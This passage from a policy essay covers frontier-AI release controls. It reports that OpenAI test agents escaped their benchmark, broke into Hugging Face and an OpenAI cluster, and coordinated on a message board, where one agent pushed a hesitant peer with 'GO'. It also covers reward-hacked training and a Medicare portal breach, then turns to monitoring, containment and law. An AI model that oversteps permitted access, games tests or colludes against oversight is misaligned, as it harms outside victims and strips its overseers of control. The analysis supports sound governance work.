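| 8 July | They reached the internet again | Nothing reported |
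| 11–13 July | They broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July |
| 19 July | They took control of an OpenAI research cluster | A security alert started an investigation |
| 20–21 July | Their access ended as OpenAI removed it | OpenAI connected the two incidents, stopped the tests and made its role public |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's security monitoring. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

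OpenAI didn't know for about a week that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to find out whether the breach had exposed its own data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

### Why the agents did it

ExploitGym included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents also had very large token budgets and rarely gave up. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the improvised message board where the attack developed.

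OpenAI traces some of the behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward, so training reinforced the cheating. OpenAI also trains agents to cooperate through an approved tool, and believes this taught them to cooperate by other means when they didn't have the tool.

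At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the agents' written reasoning. Forlini reports that they counted 1,200 agents, which exchanged about 70,000 messages, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce answers for the test. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring system worked, so that they could get the answers to pass as honest. OpenAI's version of the scoring software didn't check how an agent had got its answer, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

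Some agents declined to take part because they could see that the attack was unethical, and a few even took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. Others had doubts but dropped them. One agent paused because it thought it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's system, but carried on when another agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. A strong desire to pass a test and other agents' instructions to continue were enough for these agents to do serious damage, even without an ambitious plan of their own.

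### The Medicare portal and other cases

A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it accessed both public and non-public files. Prime minister Anthony Albanese said the agent was not believed to have accessed personal information "at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

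The breach happened in June but became public only in late September. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that Albanese told OpenAI's Sam Altman he was disappointed by the slow disclosure, and that the incident may have compromised three other government systems. If OpenAI had recognised the Medicare breach in June, it would have had a clear warning before the Hugging Face incident.

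Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. The count includes only cases OpenAI found and chose to publish, so it can't be used to estimate how often its agents misbehave. Anthropic also disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations, and Axios reports that Meta made a similar disclosure.

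### What withholding a model leaves uncontrolled

The earlier calculation, *C* − max(*A*, *S*), measures how much ability a restriction keeps from a person who wants to use it. With the research model, *A* was zero for anyone outside OpenAI, but the agents still used much of *C* on other people's computers without any outsider asking them to. Withholding a model therefore protects the public from outsiders who might misuse it, but does little to protect against the model's own actions.

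A developer needs two other protections against this. *Containment* limits what a model can reach, whatever it tries to do. *Alignment* means the model pursues the goals its developer intended and stays within its permissions. Maheshwari and colleagues ask whether a model has the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. At OpenAI, the agents' hacking ability was the means, the test score was the motive, and a flawed internal service connected to the internet was the opportunity.

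A rough calculation shows how these protections combine. Suppose that *a* is the chance that an agent tries to break out during one run, *b* the chance that an attempt would succeed if nobody intervened, and *d* the chance that somebody stops it in time. In *N* runs, the expected number of escapes is

*N* × *a* × *b* × (1 − *d*).

In an invented example, a model tries to escape once in every thousand runs, one in a hundred attempts would succeed if nothing stopped it, and half of those are stopped. A million runs would then produce five escapes on average. The calculation is the same whether or not the developer releases the model, although release would add the runs that customers start.

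Alignment lowers *a* and containment lowers *b*, but *b* also rises as models get better at hacking, so a test environment that contained last year's model may not contain this year's. The runs at OpenAI also weren't independent. An agent that found a way out could tell hundreds of others, so the calculation greatly understates the danger of a single success.

The unreleased model also had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's products. When OpenAI later repeated such tests with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. In the example above, a hundredfold drop would reduce five escapes to one every 20 million runs. A model running inside the developer can therefore be more likely to attack outsiders than the same model in a released product.

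### Can developers repair their tests?

Someone who trusts release controls could answer that the Hugging Face attack was a security failure in a test and that OpenAI can fix it. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the incident "an outlier scenario", which combined impossible tasks, very long runs and messages between agents. OpenAI can change each of these.

OpenAI locked away the weights of the research model and its relatives, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model itself. On 29 July, it found another version from the same family still running. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. Test environments now have stronger isolation and less internet access. OpenAI also requires automated monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses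 tools in training or tests. After a severe alert, staff should pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

Some evidence suggests these changes would have worked. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs this way, but not these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That result may partly reflect hindsight, because OpenAI has improved the monitors' ability to spot the kinds of behaviour it found in the investigation.

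Better monitoring would not have helped if people had misjudged the alerts. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to the message board and decided the test could continue. OpenAI repaired the known flaws in early July, but the agents found another way out within days. The research model was trained while agents could still use the first message board, so it may have started the July tests already inclined to look for one.

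Testing a model thoroughly can also conflict with testing it safely. Developers learn a model's full capability by removing safeguards, setting very hard tasks and allowing it plenty of computation, but OpenAI's agents behaved worst under these conditions. A developer could run such tests on a network cut off from the outside world, which would also make the model's weights harder to steal. That would be slow and expensive, and the agents could use only the software already on the network.

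The repairs are worth making, and they probably prevent an exact repeat of the incident. But the disclosures by Anthropic and Meta suggest that OpenAI's configuration was only part of the problem. The repairs will also have to hold against each stronger model. OpenAI treats the incident as a "warning shot" about models escaping human control.

### Using unreleased models to build their successors

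The most valuable use of an internal model may be helping to build the next one. According to Kwon and Casper, Amodei has said that Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude". They also cite Altman's goals of an automated research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Suppose an internal model can do half the work of developing its successor, ten times as fast as people, while the other half takes as long as before. A 12-month project would then take 6.6 months, with 6 for the human half and 0.6 for the model's. A developer could get this benefit from a model it never releases. Withholding a model therefore doesn't slow the growth of *C* inside the company, and may leave the public further behind.

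Keeping the model private can also help the developer because rivals can't distil a model without querying it. Apollo Research worries that a company could gain unusual economic and political power in this way before outsiders noticed. But the company would have to hide its progress from a large staff and all its computer suppliers, which gets harder as its advantage grows.

Apollo Research's other concern is loss of control. If a model helps write the code, design the training and check the results for its successor, its faults could affect the successor, and people would be less likely to notice them. In an extreme case, a model might deliberately shape its successor to serve its own goals. The Hugging Face incident gives no evidence of that, but it does show a milder version of the problem, because OpenAI's training rewarded cheating that its checks had missed, and OpenAI had to stop work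 on models derived from the model responsible.

Internal use also benefits safety. OpenAI now uses its own models to look for weaknesses in its research systems, and a ban on internal use would stop that work and any testing before release. Apollo Research instead recommends rules about who inside a company may use each model, checks before internal use begins, and boards to oversee that use.

### What the law says about internal use

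AI laws usually impose duties when a company puts a product on the market. Kwon and Casper compared four American and European laws and proposals as they stood in January 2026, and found three gaps in how those measures treat internal use.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to assess a model before using it "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word, so it is unclear which internal uses they cover. A federal proposal would penalise companies only for models that leave their custody.

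The checks also go out of date as the models change. A company might assess an internal model in January, then fine-tune it every day in February and give it new tools. By March it could be much more capable, even though no single change seemed large enough to report.

Regulators depend on companies for information about internal models. Customers, journalists and researchers learn something about a model when it is on sale, but a regulator may not know that an internal model exists. New York reduces this problem a little by requiring large developers to register, but the register lists companies, not their models.

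| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular reports | Confidential summary of internal risks every quarter | The same | A general safety framework, with detailed model reports only once a model is on the market |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report at any stage of a model's life |
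| Who decides that a model has changed enough to report | The company, by its own published criteria | The same | Largely the company |

Quarterly summaries would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. In early July, the people leading OpenAI's response didn't yet understand why the message board mattered, so they could hardly have described the danger to a regulator. Incident reports are more promising because companies must file them quickly, while others can still protect themselves. But the American reports go to state authorities, and one filed in California would not necessarily have reached the Australian government. California also protects employees who report certain dangers, which could help when staff understand a problem before their managers do.

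Maheshwari and colleagues propose a common format, so that one report can satisfy all three sets of rules. The developer would write a new report whenever it started using a substantially more capable or riskier model, and would have to argue that this use was safe. This is better than waiting for the next quarter, though the regulator would still have to take much of the argument on trust.

### The European investigations

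On 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the Commission documents voluntarily, but it judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Among other things, it asked whether the companies run their models in environments the models can't escape.

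*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. A company that broke the rules might have to pay up to 3% of its yearly sales. Officially, the Commission says only that it is assessing the replies.

The companies' best defence may be that the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development on models that are not yet on the market or in service. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, thinks this exemption clearly covers the incidents and calls it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent enters service by escaping from a test. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that a Commission official told Euronews the Act does become enforceable if a model escapes and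 affects the EU market. The official accepted that the Commission would not enforce it during testing.

The wording partly supports each side. MLex (2026) notes that the exemption explicitly excludes testing in real-world conditions, but the drafters presumably meant tests that a company chose to run in those conditions. The Commission also told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market. Kwon and Casper's reading supports this view in part, because the Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use". That phrase describes a model that writes a company's code every day better than one that is only being tested. The case for exemption may also be weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the research model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI sells a version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

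Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped to negotiate the Act, says deciding case by case is "not enough for legal certainty". He argues that the risk begins when the technology exists, not when the public can use it. The official's reading is narrower. If the Act applies only after a model has escaped and done harm, the Commission can punish a company for a badly contained test but can't require it to contain the next one beforehand. The people who spoke to Bloomberg described a broader theory, in which a company could break the Act by failing to assess risks during the research itself. That would give developers a reason to improve containment before a model escapes, but the research exemption makes this reading the hardest to defend.

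## Can governments make the controls hold?

A company can restrict its own model, but it can't stop a rival from offering an equally capable one. Suppose five developers each have a model that can find all 60 flaws in the earlier invented example. Four of them let ordinary customers find only 15, and the fifth publishes its model's weights. A customer who can run the fifth model finds all 60, even if one of the other four companies tightens its limit to 5. If the fifth company instead adopts the others' rules, the customer finds only 15. The other companies have little power over the fifth, but governments may have more. In June 2026, the United States showed some of what a government can do.

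### An order that ruled out licensing

On 2 June, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for vetting leading models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Because these partners get the model first, the public may wait longer than 30 days. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft had allowed the government 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted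 14.

The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. According to an article on the legal site Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have imposed one without a statute. Ten days after the signing, officials turned to an existing export-control statute.

### How Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic had told the government several times that it would release Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and nobody objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had got past some of the model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models. At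 least five other companies also called officials.

The next day, officials spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. they gave the company 90 minutes to do so. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring government approval before it made Fable 5 or the restricted Mythos 5 available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

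American customers lost access too. The government treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as a "deemed export", so the directive covered a German customer in Berlin, a German student in Boston, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could obey only by cutting off everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this and wanted to block the model for Americans as well.

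Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need ways to check nationality. Such checks might let a company keep serving its American customers under a future directive. But resellers already use fake IDs to get Chinese customers into Claude, and they could probably get past nationality checks too.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

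Officials believed the bypass exposed dangerous hacking abilities. One told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration so the government could strengthen its own defences first. Another source, familiar with the government's thinking, said Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" by dismissing the problem as isolated.

Anthropic and the US government already distrusted each other. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that officials had approved 111 organisations to use Mythos through Project Glasswing. Anthropic later told the officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the officials suspected of ties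 to China. The NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable launched.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) criticizes the government's letter for giving no specific details of the danger. The company called the bypass narrow and said that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That is plausible, because by December 2025 AISI had found universal jailbreaks, which are much more serious than a narrow bypass, in every system it had tested. Anthropic did want the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear and transparent procedures.

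Security experts mostly took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, who read Amazon's report, said the researchers had asked the questions that ordinary defenders would ask. Alex Stamos of Stanford reviewed an analysis of the report and found no risk that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't also pose, as ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports.

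They argue convincingly that the bypass did not justify a recall. Their argument is less convincing against the broader worry that only a new set of safeguards stood between the public and the most capable hacking model yet sold. Anthropic itself had spent two months warning people about Mythos. But officials knew the release date in advance and could have raised that worry before hundreds of millions of people had access.

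### The terms of Fable's return

*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed offline for a few more days, although it had the same abilities and many more safeguards. This order makes sense only if officials trusted their knowledge of who was using Mythos 5 more than they trusted Fable 5's refusals. The government lifted all the controls on 30 June.

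By then Anthropic had trained the new classifier. It also promised to give the government earlier access to leading models and their safeguards, with staff to help test both. It would report significant jailbreaks quickly, share its threat reports before publishing them, and provide computing power for government research. Anthropic called these promises commitments, not conditions, and some extended work it was already doing. But it worked them out while officials were deciding whether it could sell its best models.

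### OpenAI waits for permission

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 Sol to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it gave the model to only about 20 customers. The Associated Press reported that the administration had approved these customers. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, quotes OpenAI as saying that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. OpenAI said such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news". The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, and the model went on sale the next day (Forlini, 2026).

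The public waited 13 days, well within what the order allowed for. OpenAI had also judged that the model fell below the company's own risk threshold. No formal order made OpenAI wait, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic after declining a similar request.

The review dealt with customers' access to the model, but the model's part in the break-in at Hugging Face did not depend on that access. The agents in OpenAI's tests had regained internet access on 8 July, the day the administration approved the launch.

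### Critics on the left and the right

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation concluded that the United States now had a de facto licensing system. The foundation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the June order created one from the start, despite what its text promised. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that the controls would hold back American companies but not criminals, who don't care what the law lets them export.

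The Center for American Progress is more worried about abuse of power. Without public rules, a president could approve one company's model and delay a competitor's, or name a political party as a "trusted partner" shortly before an election. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained of "appointees in Washington deciding who's in and who's out", according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

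The Center for American Progress and Transformer both accept government control in principle. Transformer thinks that truly dangerous models probably need it, but calls this version arbitrary because officials acted after the release and without formal tests or agreed thresholds. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

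A statute would also settle some doubts about the law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the directive stood on "very shaky legal ground" and relied on powers never designed for publicly available models that people use through an API. Courts have also treated published computer code as a form of protected speech. Companies may still obey an order like this one, because they could lose customers long before a lawsuit ended.

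### The vetting scheme since August

The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by its deadline in early August. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The administration was still keeping the document secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that nobody outside could tell whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

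Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended briefings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the 30-day review, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs and limits on employees' access. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the ones they plan to release. This makes the test more accurate, but by then staff may have been using the model internally for months.

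There is a good argument for keeping the hacking tests classified, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass them. But that argument doesn't apply to which companies the rules cover or what happens when a model fails, which the government also keeps secret. Large developers got to see the framework, but most open-source developers did not. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and the right wants the government to publish the framework.

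### What each power can reach

| Power | What it can affect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| US export directive | A hosted American model, within hours | Weights already published, answers users have saved |
| US vetting framework | Closed American models shortly before release | Open-weight models, foreign models, earlier internal use |
| EU AI Act | A model's availability in the EU, wherever its developer is based | Use elsewhere, copies already downloaded |
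| Chip and remote-computing rules | Training and large-scale running of future models | Existing models on a modest number of chips |
| Criminal law | People who misuse any model | Attackers abroad whom the police can't arrest |

The directive of 12 June worked so quickly because Anthropic still controlled Fable 5's weights. If the company had published them on 9 June, it could have taken down its download page when Lutnick's letter arrived three days later, but it could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

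Under a published EU law, the European Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the EU market, as well as fine developers, The Next Web reported in August. These powers apply to Chinese and American developers alike. A company hosting a model can comply with a restriction by blocking European users. If the model is open-weight, the Commission could press the developer and European hosting companies to stop offering it. That would make the model harder for ordinary businesses to use but wouldn't affect a criminal who already has a copy. The threat of losing the European market also matters only to developers that want to sell there.

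### Controlling chips

Chip rules take effect much earlier in a model's life. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in data centres outside China, which the existing restrictions on shipments didn't prevent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule of 19 November as a way to close this gap.

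Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that it knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Data centres already serving such companies have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for many chip exports to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries because officials fear that chips will reach China through them.

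"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it counts for about 15,800 units. The limit is therefore

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

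DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million processor-hours on chips of similar speed. Training it on 760 such chips would have taken about five months, and leading models now need much more computing. A Chinese lab that stays under the limit would therefore struggle to train a new leading model on rented chips. But 760 chips would be enough to run eleven copies of Kimi K3, at the 64 processors per copy that Moonshot recommends, so the rule does much less to stop people from using existing models.

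The earlier formula for the time a rival takes to catch up gives a sense of the possible effect. If efficiency improves 3.6-fold a year, each halving of the rival's computing budget adds

log 2 / log 3.6 ≈ 0.54 years,

or about six and a half months. That would more than double the recent lag in hacking ability. The real effect will probably be smaller, because a lab could use Chinese chips, smuggle American ones, or distil more from other companies' models.

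The November rule also formally ended most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including its export classification for model weights. Five months earlier, the United States had used broader export powers against two hosted models.

### Why open weights are the hardest case

The American framework exempts open-weight models, and nothing in it may be read as restricting them after release. Officials therefore vet releases that a company can reverse, but not open-weight releases, which it can't. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes an administration trying to reduce security risks without regulating so heavily that it loses the race with China. It also noted, on 5 August, that open models did not yet match the most advanced American ones, but within about a month GLM-5.3 had come close to Mythos Preview.

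Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported the same day that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models. That would do little by itself, because American vetting would cover Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, but leave China's stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro on the internet. American export controls don't help much either. They generally don't apply to software that its developer has already published, and Moonshot, which develops Kimi, doesn't need the US government's permission to publish its own.

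The Chinese government supports open release. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan, from July 2025, calls for cross-border open-source communities and for sharing basic resources to make AI cheaper to develop and use. Publishing weights also wins foreign users for Chinese companies that can't match American spending. Events in June made their models more attractive abroad. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos early that month, after weeks of negotiation, and that the directive took it away within days. A foreign government that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro doesn't have to worry that Washington will switch it off. The power to recall a hosted model makes it safer to release, but it also gives other countries a reason to choose open weights.

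A ban on foreign nationals would also exclude the staff of Britain's AISI, which helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Chatham House argues that shutting out allied safety institutes leaves everyone with less evidence about the risks, and that blocking models just before release does nothing to slow the development of better ones.

### What an agreement would have to cover

In June, the G7 countries discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries access to the most advanced models. It could help allies defend themselves, but it leaves out China, where the best open-weight models come from. In July, the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which has a much wider membership but is less likely to agree on anything binding.

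On 30 November, Britain's Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, the governments that matter most for such an agreement. Independent checks would make it harder for a developer to ignore a dangerous ability, but they wouldn't stop the developer from publishing the model's weights afterwards unless the countries also agreed on what must happen after a bad result.

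An agreement would need a rule for open weights to raise the standards of the weakest developer. A sensible rule would require developers to fine-tune a model as an attacker might and test it before publishing the weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The danger thresholds would have to stay the same regardless of what rivals had already released. The agreement would also need to set minimum security requirements for weights and oblige members to warn other countries when a model escapes from a test.

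Governments would then have to check that others comply. A model's weights fit on a storage drive, and no inspector can prove that a country has no hidden copy. Large data centres are easier to find, and officials can count chips, so inspectors could look for big undeclared training runs. But they could miss advances that come from post-training an existing model, as GLM-5.3's did.

Developers outside the agreement would have a commercial reason to stay out, because they would gain the customers that members turn away. Members could offer early defensive access to those who join and deny chips or market access to those who don't. But the number of developers they need to persuade will grow as training gets cheaper. An agreement among the current leaders would gain time, probably more than a single company's restraint does.

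Governments seem more likely to make controls hold for biology than for hacking. They want hacking tools for themselves, and Chatham House cites reports that Anthropic's engineers help the NSA use Mythos in operations against adversaries. No government gains if amateurs learn to make pathogens, and an epidemic that starts in one country can reach all the others. Filtering training data also removes biological knowledge from a model more cleanly than it removes hacking skill, so a Chinese developer could accept a rule on biology and still publish its model's weights.
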